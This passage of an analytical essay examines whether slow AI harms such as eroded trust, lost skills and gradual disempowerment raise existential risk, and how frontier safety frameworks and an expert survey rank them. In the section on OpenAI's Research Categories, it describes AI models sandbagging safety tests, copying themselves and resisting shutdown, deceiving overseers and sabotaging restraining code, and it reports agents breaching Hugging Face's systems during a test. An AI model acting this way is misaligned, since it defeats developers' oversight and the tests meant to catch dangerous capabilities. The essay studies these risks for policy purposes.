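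Ord's phrase allows for a collapse after years of decline. It concerns what counts as the catastrophe, and such a collapse still has a moment when recovery becomes impossible. His idea of a risk factor covers the years before that moment. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis adds the claim that harms nobody would call existential could be the main cause of the collapse, so that even a modest trigger would be enough to set it off.

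She explains this with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. The process starts with a disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model. The disturbance spreads to whatever depends on that model, much as a small trading error can set off a chain of automatic orders in a financial market. The effects then grow, because other systems build on the wrong output or because the disturbance travels in a loop and comes back larger each time. Finally society reaches a threshold, where a small push causes an abrupt change. Each disruption also makes society less able to correct itself, so the next one is more likely to do lasting damage.

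If a society fails only when a shock exceeds some threshold, erosion can lower that threshold and let more common shocks cause failure. The worked example left out this effect because it used a fixed list of rare shocks. Suppose a society can withstand any shock smaller than the kind that comes once a century, and that shocks at least half that size come twice as often. If erosion halves what the society can withstand, it will face an overwhelming shock every 50 years on average instead of every 100.

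Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected household devices run much of daily life. Five kinds of slow damage have built up by then:

| Slow damage | State of the world in 2040 | Part in the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible | Old divisions turn into civil unrest |
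| Insecurity | Criminals control networks of hijacked devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens | A cyberattack shuts down power grids |
| Surveillance and loss of trust | Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do | Distrust hampers efforts to restore order |
| Economic destabilisation | Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone, and the richest 0.1 per cent hold over 70 per cent of wealth | Markets crash, and people riot |
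| Rights infringement | People censor themselves, and AI systems single some of them out unfairly | None of its own |

The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, and AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

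The trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would severely test even a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much of the disaster comes from the earlier damage. Finding out would require imagining the same attack on a world without the five harms and comparing the results. The engineered pathogens, arguably the most dangerous item in the table, play no part in the scenario.

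Kasirzadeh also doesn't explain what would stop the survivors in her scenario from rebuilding, though she writes that irreversible collapse becomes a real possibility. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be worldwide, leaving no unaffected region to help, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. In the terms of the earlier calculation, her account bears mostly on the chance that the response fails and only a little on the chance of no recovery.

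Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds for other work to set. She writes that this would take risk assessment, historical precedent, expert judgement and regular updating. She answers the objection that the process is too complex to predict by arguing that its complexity is a reason to monitor it, with a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do. But without thresholds, people monitoring the five harms could record more fakes and more unemployment every year and still not know whether society was close to collapse. The lack of thresholds also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a decade of damage with no collapse might only mean that the threshold is further away. Kasirzadeh suggests computer simulations as a next step. These could show which connections matter most, but they would need real data before anyone could trust the threshold they produced.

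It is also uncertain how often the harms would coincide. If each of the five were present half the time, independently of the others, all five would be present together about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if a common cause always made them occur together. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis therefore depends heavily on AI harms making one another worse, or at least occurring together. The studies of persuasion, courts and skill each measured one kind of damage, so they provide little evidence of either.

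### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems did this work more cheaply, people would lose much of the influence that being needed gives them. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them.

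All of this can happen without any AI system planning it. Companies replace workers to stay competitive, states adopt AI to keep up with rivals, and individuals use it because it is useful. Remedies in one area can weaken people in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

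Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people might be richer than ever, but AI systems would make most decisions and most economic activity would have little to do with what people want. In their more extreme outcome, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could not afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the milder outcome as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own goals. If the loss were permanent, it would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe.

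The slow process is therefore itself the catastrophe, and no shock has to follow it:

| | Accumulative hypothesis | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What the slow process does | Weakens society's ability to withstand a shock | Takes away people's influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| Need for a shock | Yes | No |
| The catastrophe | A collapse with no recovery | A permanent loss of influence |
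| What would prevent it | Repairing the damage in time, or containing the trigger | Keeping or regaining influence before the loss becomes permanent |

People can lose influence over their government without the government becoming worse at handling shocks. A state run by AI systems might detect and contain a pandemic faster than any present government, even if its citizens had no say. Tests of response capacity would miss this loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, which affects whether people can understand their own laws.

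A partial loss of influence could still be a risk factor. If people no longer understood the systems that supplied their food and power, they would be less able to respond when one of those systems escaped control. In an estimate of total risk, this partial loss would then count as erosion rather than under the separate term for permanent disempowerment.

Some writers combine the two theories. Chin defines gradual loss of control as Kasirzadeh would, as an accumulation of disruptions that ends in a critical event, but illustrates it with a flowchart based on Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which people lose their jobs and then the means to survive. Chin's historical example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it wiped almost $1 trillion off US share values. This fits Kasirzadeh's pattern, because firms had adopted the algorithms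 over years and the fall took minutes. But prices rebounded within half an hour, so the crash is also an example of a system that recovered.

### How long erosion has to last

Gradual disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Erosion can contribute to one even if people later repair it completely. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a severe pandemic each decade, erosion raises the chance that the response fails from 10 to 15 per cent, and a failed response has a 10 per cent chance of ending in no recovery. If erosion lasts the whole decade, it adds

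2% × (15% − 10%) × 10% = 0.01 percentage points

of existential risk. If people fully repair the damage after five years, the chance that a pandemic arrives during the erosion is 1 per cent instead of 2, so erosion still adds 0.005 points. The addition is proportional to how long the erosion lasts:

| Erosion lasts | Chance of a pandemic in that time | Added existential risk (percentage points) |
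|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% | 0.01 |
| 5 years | 1% | 0.005 |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.001 |
| 6 months | 0.1% | 0.0005 |

In 99 cases out of 100, no pandemic comes during the five years, and society ends up as strong as it would have been without the erosion. In the remaining case, the pandemic hits while society is weakened. Damage that people could have repaired a few years later can therefore contribute to a permanent collapse.

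Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires society to be weak only when the trigger arrives, so temporary recoveries can interrupt the decline. Her diagram of the hypothesis shows this as a zigzag.

The table assumes that a pandemic is equally likely every year, but erosion adds more risk when shocks are more likely. If the chance of a pandemic were 1.6 per cent in the first half of the decade and 0.4 per cent in the second, five years of erosion would add 0.008 points in the first half and 0.002 in the second. A pandemic could be more likely early on if new technology made a pathogen easier to build before defences caught up.

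The table also assumes that pandemics and erosion are unrelated, but an attacker could release a pathogen and start a disinformation campaign at the same time. If every pandemic came with such a campaign, a few months of erosion each time could add the full 0.01 points per decade.

Some damage lasts much longer than its cause. In the invented profession from the section on skill, ten years of halved recruitment cut the number of specialists from 3,000 to 2,500. If recruitment then returned to normal but employers didn't recruit extra people to fill the gap, the shortage would last another 30 years, until everyone from the small intakes had retired.

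### Public reaction and conflict

People are unlikely to watch all this happen without doing anything. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both theories for assuming that people would. He argues that both include only reinforcing feedback, in which harm leads to more harm, and leave out balancing feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. In his view, the most disruptive event might be social, because people's expectations of powerful AI might provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop its development before the technology arrives.

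Jedlička gives historical examples of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 a union of American screenwriters demanded protection against the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, partly because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier generations were. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States and has stronger social protections, while the Communist Party controls its use in China. A single worldwide decline would therefore be less likely than several diverging paths.

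The examples show that people often resist disruptive technology, but they are much weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Some of the forces he describes would also help AI spread. People who owe their jobs to AI companies might form a bloc to defend those companies, and people may become attached to AI companions. He cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. He also admits that conflict could turn violent and that suppressing it could delay change for decades. Past societies' success in correcting themselves is no guarantee, he adds, because we can learn only from those that survived. Since he doesn't estimate how strong any of these forces are, his critique gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the overall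 risk is lower.

He also somewhat overstates his charge that the theories contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh mentions in a footnote that balancing feedback may eventually fail to contain an escalating process, and lists how to detect warning signs of that failure as an open question. She also mentions public resistance to surveillance, but only as a cause of more government surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against handing too much over to machines.

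Kulveit and colleagues also have a reply to the critique as a whole, since their theory largely describes how balancing feedback disappears. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and a mass protest can succeed if police officers refuse to attack the crowd. If AI systems replaced both the workers and the police, strikes and protests would be less effective, and a state with enough surveillance could predict unrest and stop it early. On the point about diverging countries, they reply that countries that limited AI to protect their citizens' influence might fall behind economically, so that the most powerful economies would be those where people had the least say.

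These are all predictions, and they depend on timing. People have the most leverage now, while employers and governments still need them, but they have less reason to act because the losses are still small. Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues largely about whether enough people would organise before that leverage was gone. It would be useful to know whether strikes over AI win fewer concessions in industries where AI can already do more of the work.

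Jedlička's critique weakens the case for gradual disempowerment more than the case for the accumulative hypothesis. Disempowerment has to be permanent and worldwide to count as an existential catastrophe, so a successful reversal in a few large countries might be enough to prevent it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, erosion can do its harm in a few years. If public pressure led to full repair after five years, half the added risk in the pandemic example would remain. A violent reaction might also weaken institutions further or become a shock itself.

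### AI as a security factor

Loss of trust in AI may limit further harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. The report treats this as a cost because slower adoption delays benefits too. But it is also a form of balancing feedback, because people would use AI less if it did enough visible harm. This feedback would be weak for harms that users don't notice, such as the gradual loss of a skill while the system does the work.

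Adoption is also very uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Places that use little AI should suffer less direct erosion from it, and might keep skills that others had lost. But many of them have fewer doctors and laboratories, so they may not be able to make up for failures elsewhere.

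AI can also strengthen a society's ability to respond to shocks. Bengio and colleagues point to useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education, and they treat building societal resilience as part of managing AI risk, alongside technical safeguards. Chin notes that a model that can break into computer networks can also help defend them, and that one with dangerous biological knowledge can help with medical research. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent a person's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for people to follow, and better forecasting tools to give societies more warning. AI that corrects false beliefs or helps courts review documents might reverse some of the damage that other uses of AI cause.

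Gains and losses at different steps can cancel out. Suppose erosion raised the chance of a failed response to a pandemic from 10 to 12 per cent, while AI-designed medicines cut the chance of no recovery from 10 to 8 per cent. Their product would fall slightly, from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent, and AI would on balance be a weak security factor for pandemics.

But AI could protect against one shock while weakening the response to another, as the example of lost skill showed. In the earlier worked example, loss of control over AI carried a risk of 0.2 per cent per decade and the pandemic 0.02 per cent. If AI halved the pandemic risk, it would remove 0.01 percentage points. If dependence on AI raised the risk from loss of control by a tenth, it would add 0.02 points, and total risk would rise. So better vaccines alone should not reassure someone who expects loss of control to account for most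 existential risk.

### What the comparison with social media shows

Social media is the nearest precedent for a technology that affects billions of people through small, repeated encounters. In an October 2026 position paper, Li and colleagues use this precedent to argue that AI developers cannot conclude that a system is safe for long-term use just because each of its answers is acceptable. They borrow the word "accumulative" from Kasirzadeh, among others, but apply it mostly to how repeated conversations affect individual users. Their definition does not require a trigger or a collapse.

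Li and colleagues support the argument with research on social media feeds. In one study, people who received positive feedback for posts expressing moral outrage became more likely to express outrage later. Each post may have followed the rules, and a moderator checking posts one at a time would have missed the pattern. Li and colleagues think a chatbot could create tighter feedback loops, because it writes its reply to fit what the user has just said and may remember earlier conversations. For example, a flattering assistant might encourage a user to share more, then use those details to steer the user's choices.

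They call this a mechanism to test, and say explicitly that the comparison doesn't prove that AI does the same harm or show how large any harm would be. The social media evidence is mixed. In a study of adolescents, the association between using social media and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. Results for chatbots are also mixed. Three weeks of conversations with a flattering AI system made people less satisfied with their real social interactions, but a four-week randomised trial found no significant effects from the type of chatbot or conversation assigned. People in the trial who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use.

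What people choose to read shapes their views, and their views shape what they choose next. Li and colleagues note that this feedback loop doesn't always escalate, because other experiences can weaken it. They also cite a study in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased political polarisation, so an attempt to correct the damage can backfire.

None of these studies measured response capacity. Li and colleagues say only in passing that accumulated effects might contribute to a later catastrophe. Someone who has become lonelier because of a chatbot may be just as willing to follow a quarantine. To connect the research with existential risk, a long-term study would have to measure something that matters in a shock, such as whether participants follow official advice during a local flu outbreak or can still do part of their job unaided.

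Studies like that take years, and governments would have to decide what to do in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. In the pandemic example, each year that the erosion goes unrepaired adds 0.001 percentage points of existential risk. Whether that justifies acting early depends on how much a measure costs and how easily a government could reverse it if later evidence went against it. Keeping an emergency team well practised, for instance, would be easy to stop and would be useful even if AI caused no erosion.

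## How developers and regulators choose which risks to test for

AI developers have to choose what to test each time they release a new model. Several companies publish their rules for choosing, partly to comply with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI's rules explicitly include irreversibility as a criterion, and the company stopped tracking persuasion when it adopted them.

### OpenAI's five criteria

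OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities the company tests most closely in its models. It lists three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches the higher Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

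To become a Tracked Category, a capability has to create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI asks |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Is there an identifiable causal route from advanced AI to severe harm? |
| Measurable | Can OpenAI build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm? |
| Severe | Could the harm reach the level that OpenAI defines as severe? |
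| Net new | Was the harm out of reach, at that scale or cost or for that kind of attacker, with the tools of about 2021? |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, would people feel the severe harm immediately, or lack any feasible way to avert it? |

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately chose a high threshold and deals with lesser harms by other means. The definition has no time limit, so thousands of deaths spread over a decade would count.

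The criterion most likely to exclude slow harms is the last one, but it excludes fewer of them than its name suggests, because a harm needs to meet only one half of it:

| | People could still repair or prevent the harm | No feasible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Felt immediately | Meets the criterion: a cyberattack blacks out a country until engineers restore power | Meets the criterion: a nerve agent kills thousands of people in a city |
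| Felt slowly | Does not meet it: public trust declines over years but could recover | Meets the criterion: an infection spreads silently, kills years later and has no treatment |

OpenAI's criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and remediable. A gradual loss of skill would meet it if nobody could feasibly rebuild the skill in time. Whether a harm meets the criterion also depends on which event counts as the outcome, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to decide. For example, distrust of health agencies could build up for years and then let an outbreak get out of control. The criterion might exclude this harm if the outcome is the distrust, which is slow and perhaps reversible, but not if the outcome is the deaths, which are neither slow nor reversible.

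The criteria still allow for some indirect harms. Self-improvement is a Tracked Category, although faster AI research does not kill anyone directly. OpenAI says that rapid progress could produce new capabilities and risks faster than its oversight can handle them, including risks to human control of AI, and calls this danger "potentially irremediable". It makes a similar argument about cyber capabilities, saying that a model able to both bypass the company's technical controls and work for long periods without direction might compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all other risks. In the terms of the earlier calculation, such a model would have a multiplier for every other shock that OpenAI tries to prevent.

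### Capabilities that weaken OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI also has a second list, which it calls Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but still need work. A capability can get onto it because OpenAI doesn't yet understand the threat well enough to measure it rigorously. It can also get there if it causes no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards that OpenAI relies on against the Tracked Categories. The list has five entries:

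| Research Category | What a model might do | OpenAI's possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model if the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform worse on safety tests than in real use | Find a way to draw out its full ability, or assume the worst plausible result |
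| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the code that restrains it | Require safeguards that would still work against such a model |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone build a weapon undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

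Sandbagging is an example of the second route. Suppose a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus but deliberately fails the biology test. The failed test itself harms nobody, but OpenAI would then release the model without the safeguards it needs. Sandbagging is a risk factor because it makes a catastrophe more likely by weakening detection, and OpenAI studies it for that reason.

However, the rule protects only OpenAI's own safeguards. If a model made people less willing to follow quarantine, it would weaken society's defence against the same virus, but that effect would not qualify the capability as a Research Category. The limit may exist partly because OpenAI can inspect its own monitoring systems much more easily than it can measure a country's trust in health officials. OpenAI does consider outside defences in one place, where it observes that few societal safeguards exist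 against a novel pathogen and says it should help improve public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the Critical biological threshold.

OpenAI also has weaker obligations for the second list. It commits to improving its understanding of each threat, working towards rigorous tests and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. A new model does not have to pass a threshold in these areas before release.

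### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (thezvi, 2025) that the Critical threshold for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The second version stopped tracking persuasion and did not make it a Research Category.

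OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It cites its support for proposed laws in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content, and its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops technical standards for the same purpose.

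OpenAI wrote that its framework focuses on risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it never said which criterion they failed. Mowshowitz inferred that they failed the requirement for instantaneous or irremediable harm, because he could find no other technical explanation. He accepted that it can make sense to leave out harms that people can deal with once they start, but thought that persuasion might be hard to undo because its victims would not want to undo it.

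His inference is plausible, but there are other possible readings. OpenAI's sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, so the company may have doubted that persuasion would kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It may instead have found the risk too hard to measure. OpenAI made the decision before the 2026 experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters. Those results make persuasive ability look easier to measure, but testing how far a conversation moves someone's opinion doesn't show how many deaths would follow.

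### Harmful manipulation returns in a legal document

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it meets legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. This category partly brings back persuasion, which OpenAI had stopped tracking about a year earlier.

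OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation as a risk category without setting a threshold for it, and calls its approach exploratory. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, by contrast, it describes three tiers of increasing danger, with examples of what a model at each tier could do. OpenAI also thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better against manipulation than testing it beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, since one message may look harmless until investigators find thousands like it. But monitoring starts after people have the model, and it can detect only campaigns that run on OpenAI's own systems.

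The document also defines its risks differently. They include the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Fifty deaths is a far lower threshold than the thousands in the Preparedness Framework, but the single-incident condition suits sudden harms better than slow ones. If a chatbot persuaded thousands of people to refuse a vaccine during one deadly outbreak, the harm might meet the condition, because a material contribution is enough. A decade of small losses of trust, spread over many outbreaks, would be much harder to fit under it. A slow harm could still qualify under the general wording, though, because this clause is only one example of the foreseeable and material risks of severe harm that the definition covers.

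OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced that the framework would change. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. An unreleased model called Astra also seemed likely to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Press coverage, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite.

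The changes described so far concern how OpenAI contains its models, not which harms it tests for. They include stricter isolation of the computers that run the models, and automated monitoring that uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The August announcement does not mention the five criteria or persuasion.

The revised framework does not appear to have come out yet. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the existing framework when it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large training run of a certain type, and said that the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

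### Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the EU

Mowshowitz credits Meta with proposing the irreversibility criterion before OpenAI did, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, partly informed its criteria. Meta requires an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Its framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but has no category for persuasion.

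In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, to the point where severe additional harm is likely. The harm need not be sudden or irreversible. But because the threshold concerns misuse, it would not cover gradual harm that nobody intends, such as distrust that grows as people see more fakes.

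Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* focuses on chemical and biological weapons and on AI systems that could automate research or sabotage their developers' work. It has no threshold for persuasion.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names the same four risks as OpenAI's governance document, which OpenAI wrote partly to meet the Code. Developers who sign must assess all four and look for others, and they should consider examples such as threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. The EU uses the term "systemic" for risks large enough to fall under these rules. Features that help make a risk systemic include difficulty of reversal and a tendency to set off or worsen other risks. A slow harm that weakened a society's response to a pandemic could therefore count partly because of that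 effect.

| Document | Slow harms it covers | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* | None | Four criteria, including instantaneous or irremediable |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Weakening of OpenAI's own safeguards | Five criteria for the tracked list and looser ones for research |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Deliberate manipulation | Substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm likely |
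| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | None | Thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Harmful manipulation, and others that developers identify | Four named risks, plus a search in which irreversibility is one consideration |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Harmful manipulation | Risk of severe harm, with no tiers for manipulation |

None of the six documents sets a threshold for loss of human skill or for overloaded institutions. Manipulation is probably the easiest slow harm to add because, like the harms already covered, it involves an identifiable person using the model to do something to other people, and testers can try to do the same. A hospital's staff can lose a skill without anyone misusing a model. That loss depends as much on how the hospital uses the model as on what the model can do, so a test before release would reveal little about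 it.

### How 272 experts ranked AI risks

Developers' lists can be compared with what outside specialists worry about. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

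The experts considered 24 risks from an existing catalogue and rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they split 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would do nothing new about AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

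These five risks had the highest average severity on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe if nothing new is done (95% interval) | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
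| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order means little, since the averages differ by at most 0.05 points. The chances of catastrophe differ more, and false information had the lowest of the five, so its rank must come from the weight experts gave to less extreme harm. This category covers only false information that AI systems produce or spread by accident. Deliberate disinformation was a separate risk, and the definition of dangerous capabilities also included persuasion and manipulation.

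Two of the five (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) correspond closely to what OpenAI tracks. Its Tracked Categories don't cover competitive dynamics, power centralisation or false information. These omissions alone don't show that OpenAI made a mistake, since a race between companies, for example, isn't something one model can do and so can't be measured by testing a model.

Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert which three of the 24 risks worried them most, including risks outside their own field. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 per cent of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on 26.8 per cent, power centralisation on 23.5, disinformation and influence on 22.1, and the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities on 21.6 each. Three of these five are slow harms to knowledge or to the distribution of power.

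Overreliance on AI, the category that seems closest to loss of skill, ranked eighth on this question but only 20th of 24 by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks that came to mind easily, or that the severity scale missed something that worried them. The study cannot show which explanation is right, partly because different groups answered the two questions.

The probabilities should be treated with caution because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, the participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The study's threshold for a catastrophe is a million deaths, about one person in 8,000 worldwide, which is far smaller than an existential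 catastrophe. The figures are therefore closer to the chance that a shock occurs and the response fails than to the chance that humanity never recovers.

The experts also rated who was responsible for dealing with each risk. For nearly all of the risks, they gave developers of general-purpose AI a median of 4 or 5 out of 5, and they gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar scores for most. Users and the public, whom they considered the most vulnerable, got much lower scores. On false information, one expert drew a comparison with social media, where individuals share the falsehoods but the platforms are the best place to intervene. These ratings support OpenAI's view that society has to deal with much of the problem of persuasion, but not leaving developers with a small part of the work.

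### A severity scale without interactions

The severity scale covered ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. It had no category for how one risk affects another or for a society's ability to respond to a shock.

If false information made people ignore quarantine and an engineered virus then killed two million of them, one expert might count those deaths under false information, another under weapons and a third under both. If most experts counted them only under weapons, false information would look less severe than it was, even though each expert had answered sensibly. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories separated some risks that interact, such as disinformation and declining trust in institutions. They also think experts may have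 found it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic outcome from gradual social change, which would lower slow harms in the ranking. The five-year limit probably had the same effect, because some slow harms would take longer than that to do their damage.

A later study could estimate a multiplier by asking the same experts how likely a biological weapons catastrophe would be with and without reliable public information. Asking about all 552 pairs in which one of the 24 risks could worsen another would be impractical, so the researchers would have to choose a few in advance. False information and pandemics would be a reasonable pair to start with, given the evidence on trust and infections.

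## Whether ranking by irreversibility undercounts slow harms

Developers who rank risk domains face the same problem as the experts in the Delphi study, because they have to decide where to count a death that has two causes. The argument that the irreversibility criterion undercounts slow harms runs as follows:

1. Developers who apply the criterion look at the harm that a domain causes by itself, and ask whether that harm is immediate or beyond remedy.
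2. Erosion contributes to existential risk mainly through other domains, by making the response to a pandemic, a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI more likely to fail.
3. When a response fails, developers count the damage under the domain where the shock began, or do not count it at all.
4. Their ranking therefore credits erosion with less risk than people could remove by preventing it.

In the earlier worked example, the response to a pandemic fails 10 per cent of the time without erosion. The 30 per cent chance of erosion raises the average failure rate to 11.5 per cent. A developer who uses the higher figure gets the right total risk but counts erosion's share under biological weapons. A developer who uses the lower figure, perhaps because it is based on outbreaks before AI was common, leaves that share out. Both rankings give erosion a score of zero, although preventing it would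 cut total risk by 13 per cent.

The claim about how developers apply the criterion is the easiest to dispute. OpenAI's wording allows an assessor to treat the eventual deaths as the outcome, and the company already studies some capabilities, such as sandbagging, for their indirect effects. The undercounting therefore comes from scoring each domain separately, which a developer could do under other rules too. OpenAI's criteria are at least specific enough for critics to dispute, whereas Google DeepMind's framework expressed a preference for high-risk domains without listing the scenarios behind its choice or justifying it in detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published policies, gave Google DeepMind's framework 10 per cent on prioritising severe and probable risks.

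Scoring domains separately also undercounts sudden harms. An engineered pandemic could leave governments too weak to deal with an escaped AI system, and a cyberattack could shut hospitals during an outbreak. Leaving out these indirect effects matters more for erosion because nearly all of its contribution is indirect, while biological weapons would rank high on their direct harm alone.

The conclusion is also limited, because a developer could undercount a domain's harms tenfold and still be right to rank it last. The size of the error depends on the chance of erosion and its multiplier. Even a high rank would not determine how much testing a domain should get, because that also depends on how much harm the tests would help people prevent.

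### Can people repair slow harms in time?

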